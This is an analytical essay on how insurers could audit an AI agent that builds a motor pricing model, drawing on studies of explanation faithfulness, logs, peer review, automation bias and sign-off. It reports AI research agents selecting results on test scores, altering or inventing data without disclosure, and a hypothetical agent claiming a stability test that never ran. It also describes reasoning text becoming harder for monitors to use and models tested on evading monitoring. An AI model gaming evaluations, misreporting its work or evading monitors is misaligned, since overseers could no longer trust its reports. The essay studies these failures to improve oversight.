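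gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, for instance, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Across 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for it. This suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models used as predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. For the leading models, the rate was about 7%. If the same rate applied to the reasons for the insurer's 60 judgement points, about four would mislead, and nothing would indicate which ones. The comparison is loose because the experiment used single classifications, not long builds.

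In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education, but no more common when they differed in race or sex. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant information and were not hiding a social bias. An agent with the same weakness might explain a minor setting well but an influential feature, such as postcode, badly.

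It isn't clear that newer language models are more reliable here. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and faithfulness among commercial models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what three developers had disclosed about their models' reasoning text by mid-October:

- OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text to detect misbehaviour. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and has more control over what it writes.
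- Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible and informative.
- Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less of it in the more powerful ones. It has also raised concerns about monitoring its most powerful class of models.

OpenAI cautions that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, an instruction an insurer would have no reason to give. The developers also use different tests, so nobody can rank their models from these reports. For at least two of the three, though, reasoning text has become harder to use as evidence.

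The insurer may not get the full reasoning text anyway. Developers may withhold it because rivals could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access to evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, a list that doesn't obviously include an insurer. Even if the insurer does get the text, the specifications and their results are better evidence of how the agent arrived at 0.34.

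### What logs and code reveal

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much a reviewer gains from seeing the process as well as the product. They tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that run experiments and write papers about them. The systems had to work out a hidden rule for sorting strings of coloured shapes, a task the researchers invented so that no language model could have seen it in training.

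Machine-learning researchers normally choose among models by their results on training and validation data. They keep the test data for one final check, because picking the best test score rewards luck. If the insurer's 100 specifications were all equally accurate, and each test score had an independent random error of about one point, the best score would be about 2.5 points too high.

To see whether the systems made this mistake, Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five finished experiments, whose test scores matched their other results. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. This should not have affected the selections. "Best" and "worst" in the table refer to training and validation results.

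| System | Chose the best, original scores | Chose the best, reversed | Chose the worst, original scores | Chose the worst, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems were therefore selecting on test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 did so heavily.

In another experiment, agents changed the data they were given. The researchers mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a sound model could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs, though it had not seen the test labels. In five runs, including those three, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes failed to disclose this. Agent Laboratory made similar changes in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed them.

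Some choices were arbitrary. When asked to pick four datasets from a list of 20, Agent Laboratory took the first four 82.4% of the time, even though the researchers shuffled the list. Its choice of metric also depended on which one the instructions mentioned first. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked metrics to flatter its results. But an insurer that wants to explain its agent's choices should keep the brief's exact wording and order.

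The researchers then asked a language model to find four kinds of flaw: poor choice of datasets, leaks of test data into training, misuse of metrics, and selection on test results. For each kind, it examined 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. When it had only the finished paper, it was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74.0%. It found 78% of the flaws instead of 47%, and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects instead of 44%.

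At that false-alarm rate, if one build in ten had a flaw, more than three-quarters of the alarms would be false, so an alarm should prompt an inquiry rather than settle it. The 74% may also be optimistic. Some flaws rarely occurred in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand and edited the logs to match, but a real log might contain no sign of the flaw.

Both systems are dated now that DiscoveryAgent and other newer agents have appeared, so these error rates shouldn't be applied to the insurer's agent. The advantage of seeing the logs is likely to last longer, because a finished report still leaves out most of the attempts behind it.

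### What the record costs

Storage is a minor expense. Khan and K S reduced 76 megabytes of raw transcripts, covering more than five months of work, to a chained log of 15 megabytes, partly by leaving out the text of messages, commands and files. A log like that could show that the agent refitted the postcode feature but not the resulting coefficient. The insurer needs the coefficients too, but 100 sets of them would still make a small file.

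Reading time is the larger burden. Ojewale and colleagues recommend a structured, searchable format. An actuary with three minutes to review postcode could then sort all 100 specifications by their postcode coefficient, which she couldn't do with a long transcript.

A full log can also expose secrets. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of their 45 sessions. The agent had often repeated this text in its own messages and commands. Their system filters out such text before saving anything, and a search of the finished log found none. The insurer's log would need similar protection. It would also reveal how the insurer sets its prices, so not everyone who can see the premiums should be able to read it.

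Drivers' personal data are harder to handle because privacy law generally requires a company to keep no more than it needs, while an auditor would like to keep everything. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it. One workable arrangement is to store the claims table separately, with tightly restricted access, and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The insurer can then delete a driver's record without breaking the chain, although it can't rerun the original build exactly after the deletion.

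The fingerprint of a short item, such as a postcode, can reveal the item, because there are few enough postcodes that somebody could compute the fingerprint of every one and look for a match. Adding secret random text to the item before hashing prevents this, and Khan and K S do something similar with file names.

The insurer should keep the record for as long as the model sets premiums, plus the time customers have to complain or sue. The AI Act's six-month minimum for a deployer's logs of a high-risk system would be too short here, because the overcharge became apparent only after a year of claims. The insurer could keep the specifications, approvals and fingerprints for the full period and delete the driver-level data sooner. A later reviewer could then still see that the postcode coefficient rose from 0.04 to 0.34, but could no longer test whether the excluded records had contributed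 to the rise.

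## Does human review catch what agents get wrong?

A complete audit trail helps the overcharged drivers only if somebody who reads it notices the fault. Researchers measure how often reviewers notice faults by planting a known number of mistakes, called seeded errors. Medical journals ran such trials on their peer reviewers long before agents existed, and the results give a baseline for how much qualified people miss in other people's work.

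### What peer reviewers miss

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses.

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial with ten major and 13 minor errors. The 203 people who reviewed it for an emergency-medicine journal found about a third of the major errors, and two-thirds of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, while the 15 who recommended acceptance had found only 17%. This link between approval and missed errors is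 a concern for anyone relying on human sign-off.

Training reviewers doesn't seem to help much. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues gave 607 reviewers papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, and a short course made little difference to how many they found in later ones.

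The comparison is somewhat unfair to the actuary, because journal reviewers are unpaid, usually don't have the data or code that she has, and may stop once they have found enough to reject a paper. Her licence is also at stake. But if she did no better than they did, a model with eight serious faults would still have five or six after her review.

### Automation bias

People supposedly wrote those medical papers. When software produces the work, a reviewer may also defer to it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, psychologists who studied automated cockpits, distinguished two forms of this automation bias. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite better evidence against it. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the automation didn't point it out.

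The actuary could make both errors in one afternoon. She makes the first if she accepts the coefficient of 0.34 because the agent reported it, although the log shows much weaker effects in earlier specifications. She makes the second if the agent's report has no warning that the stability test never ran, and so she doesn't ask about it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) describes an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task, either with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The students without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its advice even when gauges they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it.

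A much larger experiment suggests that effort is part of the reason. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to both flag and correct wrong suggestions accepted more of them than those who only had to flag them. Attitudes to AI mattered more than age or education, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review written by a panel of experts for governments, cites this experiment as a reason for caution about human oversight.

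The actuary has a similar incentive, since rejecting the agent's outlier rule would make more work for her than accepting it.

It isn't clear how far such results apply to professionals. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared experiments that disagreed about automation bias. Nine had found it and four had not. Most of the nine used either online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or experts on a task unlike their own work. In all four of the others, experts did a task that matched their jobs. Three studies that used experts on a realistic task did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker. (The groups in the survey add up to ten studies, not nine, so these counts are approximate.)

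Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants had no reason to check. This is plausible, so we should give the crowd-worker results less weight when we think about an actuary. But her position is less favourable in two other ways. The survey found more automation bias when people had to predict an uncertain future from incomplete data, which is what a claim-frequency model does. Some of the studies it covers also found that people relied on AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, and the actuary sees the agent's finished model first.

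### Does being accountable make people check?

Sign-off is based on the belief that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again with students and an imperfect automated aid. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds.

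What a person is accountable for therefore seems to matter. The result gives no reason to think that accountability for speed would help. Yet the executive will ask the actuary about speed this week, while a disciplinary panel may ask about accuracy in two years or never.

The effect has been harder to reproduce with professionals. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and told some that they would have to justify their performance, which made no significant difference. However, the pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern afterwards and had not randomly assigned pilots to feel accountable, so perhaps careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible.

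The peer-review trial by Godlee and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of a signature. They asked some reviewers, chosen at random, to sign their reports. The signers found an average of 1.7 or 1.8 weaknesses, depending on whether they knew who had written the paper, compared with 1.9 to 2.1 for anonymous reviewers. The difference could easily be due to chance, but nothing in these results suggests that signing helped. Signing might have a stronger effect on an actuary, who risks her career when she signs a model, than on a reviewer, who risks some embarrassment.

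Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider psychological research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. It works best when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgement, and has not revealed what it wants to hear. Requiring a signature does not on its own create these conditions. The pricing manager's view of postcode is in the brief, so the actuary knows what one important listener would like her to conclude.

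### Eight reviewers and 36 errors

The most relevant experiment comes from the team behind DiscoveryAgent, the research agent that built the star classifier. Queen and colleagues took a partly completed run in which the agent was developing a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, and had AI write it up as a research paper. Language models then suggested 75 ways to misrepresent the code or the logs. The researchers dropped the easy ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could reasonably find in the time allowed, then inserted the remaining 36 into the paper.

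Eight people reviewed the corrupted paper under a self-timed one-hour limit. Four received the paper and the code. The other four also received the agent's checkpoints (saved records of each step) and an *audit agent* that could search all this material and answer questions but not change anything.

| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
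| Reports that matched a seeded error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different seeded errors found, per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of the 36 errors found, per reviewer | 0.7% | 9.7% |

In the paper, when reviewers had the audit agent, the share of reports that matched a seeded error rose about ninefold, from 4.8% to 42.4%. The number of seeded errors found per person rose fourteenfold, from 0.25 to 3.50. The second increase is larger because they also reported more problems. The per-person count is closer to what a signer cares about, which is how many errors she catches.

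Both ratios are fragile because they depend on a single success in the first group. If those four reviewers had found two errors between them instead of one, the fourteenfold gain would have been sevenfold. The experiment also changed several things at once. The first group had no checkpoints and was barred from using AI tools, so we can't tell how much the audit agent contributed beyond what an ordinary coding assistant could have done. Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary.

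The last row of the table is my reading of the counts rather than a headline result, but it matters more for sign-off than either ratio. Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer missed about nine in ten of the seeded errors. People probably catch more in ordinary work, since the researchers had removed the easy errors and reviewers had only an hour, or 100 seconds for each of the 36 errors. But the actuary has only three minutes for each judgement point, and she doesn't know how many errors there are.

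A report that matched no seeded error could still be right, because the agent's paper may have had other faults. Some reviewers also corrected the audit agent. One pointed to evidence in a figure that contradicted the audit agent's claim of a numerical error, and the agent withdrew the claim.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

Reviewers did better in an experiment with a narrower task. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) presents an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the judge's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these changes counted as valid planted errors. The instructions warned that the judge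 could be wrong but did not mention the altered scores.

The experts marked clear disagreement with 44% of the seeded errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. They caught undeserved praise somewhat more often than undeserved criticism.

The experts seldom changed their own scores, doing so 21% of the time when the judge was wrong and 17% when it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts can recognise a bad output without acting on it. I read these low rates more cautiously, because an expert whose first score was right had no reason to revise it when the judge disagreed. The blind first round may also explain part of the 44%, since each expert already had a score to compare with the judge's. The actuary would have no such comparison unless she fitted a simple model of her own before opening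 the agent's.

People can also catch errors while agents are still working. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in which one scientist directed a team of agents at an X-ray facility. One agent coordinated the others, which specialised in running the instrument, analysing the data or choosing where to measure next. In 59% to 68% of error corrections, more than one participant, human or agent, was involved in making, noticing or fixing the error. The scientist caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third.

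Those percentages cover only errors that somebody caught. Nobody deliberately planted errors, so the transcripts can't show how many went unnoticed. AI also did most of the classifying, although checks by people and by two OpenAI language models broadly supported the main pattern.

In one case, the scientist caught an error that the coordinating agent had missed. The agent had confirmed that the instrument would move in steps as small as 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw on a plot of the measurements that every point still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct but had never taken effect, and an agent then fixed the code. An actuary might similarly learn more from a map of the surcharges than from a log entry recording that a check passed. The agents also caught a value from the scientist that was wrong by a factor of ten.

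The best-prepared reviewers are people who have already worked on the same question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and had the papers' original authors grade the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a detection rate, but they show that a reviewer who knows the problem well need not be misled by polished, working code. However, an insurer that already had such a reviewer's finished model would have less need for an agent.

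### Can a second agent do the checking?

If people miss most errors in an hour of review, an insurer may want another agent to review the report instead, because an agent doesn't get tired and can compare every sentence with the log.

Queen and colleagues tested review by AI agents instead of humans. They falsified 25 of 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on variable stars and asked the auditing agents to find the false ones. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of false claims caught with the share of flagged claims that were false, and has a maximum of 1. The best auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's full record but 0.268 with only the report. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.67. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that an AI reviewer did little better than guessing until it had the logs and code.

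That is far better than the human reviewers did, but the task was easier because the auditor was given a list of separate claims and only had to check each one against the record. At the insurer, such an auditor would probably notice that the report calls the postcode effect stable although the stability test never ran. It might not object to the search that led to the effect, because the report could describe the chosen specification accurately.

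Auditors can miss even mismatches with the record. In the same test, run on a different coding agent's work, the researchers deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate its model. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was spread across separate experiments.

In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) studied the use of a second agent to check models as they are built. The models predict how materials such as rubber and skin respond to being stretched or squeezed. A Creator agent writes the model, and an Inspector agent running on the same language model checks the code against nine physical constraints, including that the predicted response must not depend on the observer's viewpoint. If the Inspector finds a violation, the Creator tries again. The researchers then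 ran separate numerical tests to see which of the approved models met the constraints.

| Language model | Creator alone | With Inspector | Inspector can also run the numerical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 60% | 83% |

These are the shares of approved models that passed every test. Each figure for the first two set-ups covers about 120 models, so Opus's improvement is roughly six models and could be due to chance. Kimi improved more, but two in five of the models its Inspector approved were still faulty. Access to the numerical tests helped Kimi much more than a second opinion did.

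The Opus Inspector also raised many false alarms. Of the models it flagged, 97% were sound. Tacke and colleagues regard this as erring on the safe side, and for an automatic loop it probably is, since a false alarm only leads to another attempt. But if every flag went to an actuary with three hours for the review, she would soon learn to ignore them.

The errors that Kimi's Inspector missed were mostly the kinds that Kimi's Creator found hardest to avoid, as one would expect if both roles have the same weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company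 shared more errors, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

A second reviewer adds less the more its catches overlap with the first reviewer's. Suppose the actuary catches 40% of a model's errors and a second agent also catches 40%. Together they find 64% if their catches are independent, but only 40% if they catch exactly the same errors. By this reasoning, a reviewing agent is most useful when it tends to miss different errors from those the builder and the actuary miss.

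Some evidence suggests that AI and humans miss different errors. In one video that Dong and colleagues studied, the narrator put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation, but the AI judge flagged it. The researchers count up to 16 cases in which the judge may have noticed something the group had missed, though some of these could be ordinary disagreements.

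For the motor model, a second agent is probably most dependable when it runs checks with definite answers. It can refit the model with the excluded records restored, or list the postcode coefficient from every specification. The actuary can then read the numbers herself without having to trust the agent's opinion of them.

### How close this evidence comes to a pricing model

Most of these studies are analogies. Only a few involve building a model, and none used insurance data or tested actuaries.

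| Study | Who reviewed what | Did it involve building a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-review trials | Doctors and scientists reviewed medical papers | No |
| Flight simulations | Students and pilots monitored automated systems | No |
| Beck and colleagues | Members of the public checked AI suggestions | No |
| Queen and colleagues | Eight people reviewed a paper about an agent's model | Yes |
| Tacke and colleagues | An agent reviewed another agent's models | Yes |
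| *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* | Researchers graded agents' work on their own questions | Partly, as machine-learning research |
| Dong and colleagues | Teachers checked an AI judge of videos | No |
| Luthra and colleagues | A scientist directed agents during experiments | No |

The seeded errors also differ from the postcode problem in that each had a right answer, such as a true figure in the log or a correct score for a video. The postcode specification might contain no false statement. Its fault is that the agent picked it from 100 specifications after searching for a strong effect. No experiment here measures how often reviewers catch this kind of selection. The statisticians who passed 78% of Miao and colleagues' steered analyses could not have caught it, because they saw only the chosen specification.

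### When output doubles

These experiments also gave each reviewer one piece of work, or a fixed set, to check. Agents can produce far more, and software companies have already seen how that volume affects review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. Its developers submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. As AI came to write about 90% of these requests, their number rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The number of silent approvals, in which the reviewer accepts a change without comment, also roughly doubled. Late in the period, the company kept up by sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval instead of human review.

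A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read the code, since a good change may need none. Software quality also didn't obviously suffer. Developers made 1.8 times as many changes as before and reversed 1.4 times as many, so the share they reversed fell. This is evidence against the assumption that lighter review must let more faults through.

A low rate of reversals is less reassuring for an insurer's models than for software. A faulty software change often causes a visible failure within days, and somebody reverses it. The postcode overcharge took a year of claims to show up, so an insurer that tripled its output of models could see a low rate of withdrawals for many months while errors accumulated.

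Review has also declined in open-source AI projects, though not uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations, where people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI. This gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was already reviewed less often than other people's before agents were common.

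In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of agents to work on problems in optimisation and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had produced more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could check. The researchers estimate that a full review would take months, but they found no major scientific error in the part they had examined. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

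If the motor insurer's output and staff grew as they did at the software company, the actuary would have about an hour and a half per model instead of three hours. That is roughly 90 seconds per judgement point, slightly less than the reviewers of the DiscoveryAgent paper had for each seeded error.

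## What would a signer have to check for the signature to count?

More hours would help the actuary only if she knew how to spend them. The most specific proposal comes from *Who Signs the Opinion?*, which sets three conditions for a meaningful sign-off of an agent's work:

- Reproducibility: somebody can regenerate every number behind the opinion from the original data, without the agent.
- Traceability: the signer can find where every material judgement entered the build.
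- Contestability: before signing, she can change a judgement and see the change carried through to the finished product.

All three conditions must hold for the particular opinion being signed. If only two do, the preprint's framework still allows people to use the agent's work for drafting or exploration, but nobody should rely on it to sign. The framework has a single author, who builds and runs actuarial AI tools, and nobody has yet tested it systematically on a working system. Its examples come from reserving, and the preprint acknowledges that pricing may strain the conditions differently, so applying them to the motor model extends the framework beyond those examples.

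### Regenerating the numbers

The first condition requires ordinary code to do the arithmetic and software outside the language model to copy the results into the report. The agent may still decide which calculations to run and propose assumptions for them. If a language model generates "0.34" as text, the number may be right, but no reviewer can trace it back to a calculation.

To test this, a reviewer takes the execution record and regenerates every figure without the agent. The test fails if even one material figure doesn't match. Suppose 199 of the motor report's 200 figures match. The other is in the claim that the postcode effect varies by less than 5% from year to year. No code produced that figure, because the stability test never ran. The actuary runs it herself and gets coefficients from 0.06 to 0.47 for individual years.

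Economics journals already do this kind of checking routinely. The American Economic Association's Data Editor, who oversees it there, has counted about 2,791 manuscripts since 2018 and 4,470 reports on them. That is an average of 1.6 reports per manuscript, so one attempt is often not enough.

The preprint adds a second exercise, in which the reviewer gives the agent the same data in two separate sessions and compares its choices. The choices will probably differ in places, which shows her where the agent had discretion and where she should spend her time. Agents from one vendor can share a habit, so using another company's language model for the second run would be safer.

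### Tracing the judgements

The signer first has to decide which judgements are material. A Casualty Actuarial Society study note (2023) reproduces a definition from an American Academy of Actuaries task force. Roughly, an omission or misstatement is material if it is likely to affect the main user's decisions or reasonable expectations. On that basis, the actuary picks 12 of the 60 logged points, including the target, the exclusions, the postcode feature and the class boundaries.

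She then finds a thirteenth choice that isn't in the log. The statistics library filled in missing ages with the average, which put some young drivers among the middle-aged and made middle-aged drivers look riskier. She finds it because the test works backwards from the finished model. If she had started from the log, she would have seen only the choices the agent recorded.

The actuary must be able to trace each material judgement to an instruction in the brief, a setting, a feature of the data or a recorded decision by the agent. For example, the treatment of missing ages traces to a default setting, and the postcode feature to the pricing manager's remark and entry 41 in the log. This requirement is deliberately less demanding than an explanation, because the actuary needs to know where a judgement came from so that she can assess it herself.

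The reviewer also compares the agent's stated reasons with the record and counts the mismatches. The agent's stated reason for using past claims was that they capture local traffic better than population density does. If the record shows the agent never had any traffic data, that is one mismatch.

### Changing a judgement before signing

To check the third condition, the reviewer overrides one judgement of each kind and traces the effects. The actuary replaces past claims with population density, whose coefficient of 0.08 adds about 8% instead of 40%. The software must then refit the other coefficients, redraw the rating classes and recalculate the premiums. If little else changes, a driver who would have paid $700 now pays about $540. The record should keep both the agent's choice and hers. The model fails this condition if the new coefficient appears in the report but the price table stays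 the same.

The insurer may fail the condition even if the software passes this test, because the preprint treats contestability as lost once reviewers have less time than they need to check the first two conditions. The motor model therefore fails before the review starts, since the actuary has only three hours for the whole job. The preprint also recommends tracking review times, and treats a steady fall without a documented improvement in the system as evidence that review is getting worse.

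### The actuary decides

Suppose the actuary says three hours is not enough, and the executive gives her two days. Before she opens the agent's report, she writes down that she expects a postcode coefficient between 0 and 0.15. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual article about software security, recommends this order to keep the reviewer's judgement independent. The report gives 0.34, so she starts by checking that coefficient.

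She deletes the false claim about stability, corrects the treatment of missing ages, and confirms that her overrides reach the premiums. Her decision then depends mostly on postcode.

| Position after two days | What she can honestly do |
|---|---|
| She has replaced the postcode feature with density, the premiums have changed accordingly, and she accepts the other material judgements | Sign |
| She could not settle the postcode effect, but the model works without it | Sign for the model without postcode, and state that she gives no opinion on the surcharge |
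| The executive wants her unqualified signature on 0.34, or a material figure still doesn't regenerate, or an override doesn't reach the premiums | Refuse |

Insurance regulation has forms for the middle option, a partial pass, which the preprint does not include. Under Oregon's *OAR 836-031-0670*, an actuary's opinion on reserves includes a scope paragraph listing the items she did and did not analyse. NAIC's *2024 Regulatory Guidance Document* likewise provides for reserve opinions other than "Reasonable".

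A limited signature works only if the insurer acts on the limitation. If the insurer applies the 40% surcharge anyway, the actuary's statement may protect her at a disciplinary hearing, but the 5,000 drivers still pay it.

### Estimating what the review missed

The preprint also recommends planting errors from time to time to find out whether reviewers are still checking. Suppose the insurer plants 20 errors in copies of old builds, and the actuary finds 14. Her catch rate is 70%, but with so few errors the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If a build contains three material errors on average, the number left after her review is:

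3 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.9

The signer misses an estimated 0.9 errors per build on average. Given the interval for her catch rate, the average could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6. At 0.9, if the missed errors occur independently, about 59% of the models she signs will still contain at least one. The insurer would need to plant roughly 80 errors to measure her catch rate to within ten percentage points.

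A detection rate of 70% is also optimistic. Reviewers in the DiscoveryAgent experiment found less than 10% of the planted errors, even with an AI assistant. At a rate of 10%, the actuary would miss an average of 2.7 of the three errors.

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones. Ghanem proposes a ratio that would test this:

ρ = miss rate on the agent's own errors / miss rate on planted errors

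A ρ of 1 means the planted errors are a fair sample. If the actuary misses 30% of the planted errors but 45% of the agent's, ρ is 1.5 and about 1.35 errors remain instead of 0.9. Ghanem recommends calculating ρ separately for each type of error and measuring it again whenever the language model changes.

The insurer can measure the ratio's numerator only with real errors that somebody has already found, perhaps by rebuilding a few models by hand. That leaves out errors nobody has found, which may matter most. Planted errors also tend to be false statements, so the ratio can't measure how often she misses a selected result like the postcode coefficient.

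### A selected result can pass

In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, each agent finished by writing a self-contained script that reproduced its chosen result, and the researchers logged the agent's choices. The agents on both sides of the immigration question could therefore have met the first two conditions. They could also have met most of the third, because a reviewer with the files could have changed any choice and rerun the analysis, but the two sides would still have reported opposing conclusions.

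Under the framework, tracing the postcode feature does lead the actuary to the pricing manager's remark, and she can then try alternatives, as a good actuary would. But she might try only two or three, and the three conditions don't require her to try any. The omission probably matters less in reserving, where actuaries routinely compare the results of several standard methods before choosing one.

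For the motor model, the signer should also see the range of results that other defensible choices would have given. On the immigration question, the central 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the typical confidence interval from a single analysis.

The m-value shows where a reported result falls in that range, but the actuary also needs the range in dollars. Two specifications with different postcode coefficients may give a driver almost the same premium if another feature offsets the difference. If the premiums differ, she needs to know who pays more and by how much.

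Using the m-value as a pass mark would be a mistake, because an unusual result is sometimes the right one. Developers could also tune their agents to report results near the middle, whether or not those results were right.

A more sensible fourth condition would require the signer to look at the range for each material judgement and record why she accepts the reported choice. In the invented case, 194 of 200 sampled analyses gave a smaller postcode effect. The actuary would have to record why the other six were better, and she currently has no reason to give.

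### What the checking costs

Nobody seems to have published the cost of reviewing a pricing model that an agent built. The nearest figures come from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's evaluation of AI on tasks from many occupations. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to review an AI's work, at a cost of $86. Doing the task themselves would have taken 404 minutes and cost $361.

GPT-5 finished these tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts. But when an expert reviewed every result and redid any that weren't better than a human's, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast. That figure is probably too low, because many of the redone results were good enough to use. Newer models would also need less redoing. However, Lijo (2026) calculates from the same data in *Counting the Bandages* that review time alone limits the speed-up to 3.6 times, even for a model that never fails, so only faster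 review would raise that limit.

Claims about time saved often leave out the time needed to check and correct the work. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), agents completed audit workpapers in a median of 7 to 12 minutes, compared with an estimated 2 to 12 hours for auditors. Those estimates exclude senior review and corrections, and a signer would want to know how long both take.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and language model use at 20% to 25%. This is the consultancy's own analysis, and the proportions could be very different for an agent that builds a few models a year.

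Regenerating the numbers takes relatively little work and money. According to an older account in Inside Higher Ed, one journal's verification process took an average of eight person-hours per manuscript and had a median delay of 53 days, much of it spent waiting for authors to revise their files. *Economics of Research Reproducibility* (2022) estimates that the highest level of reproducibility could cost $365 per paper. Judging the choices behind the numbers takes more work and money, and these checks don't attempt it.

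### Who pays for it

The insurer pays the actuary for her time and presumably recovers the cost through premiums. If it decides not to pay for a proper review, it saves her time, but as Lijo points out, somebody else will spend some of that time later, when the error comes to light.

His model of checking shows why the insurer may choose too little of it. Checking starts to pay when the chance of an error exceeds:

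q† = κ / (c − R)

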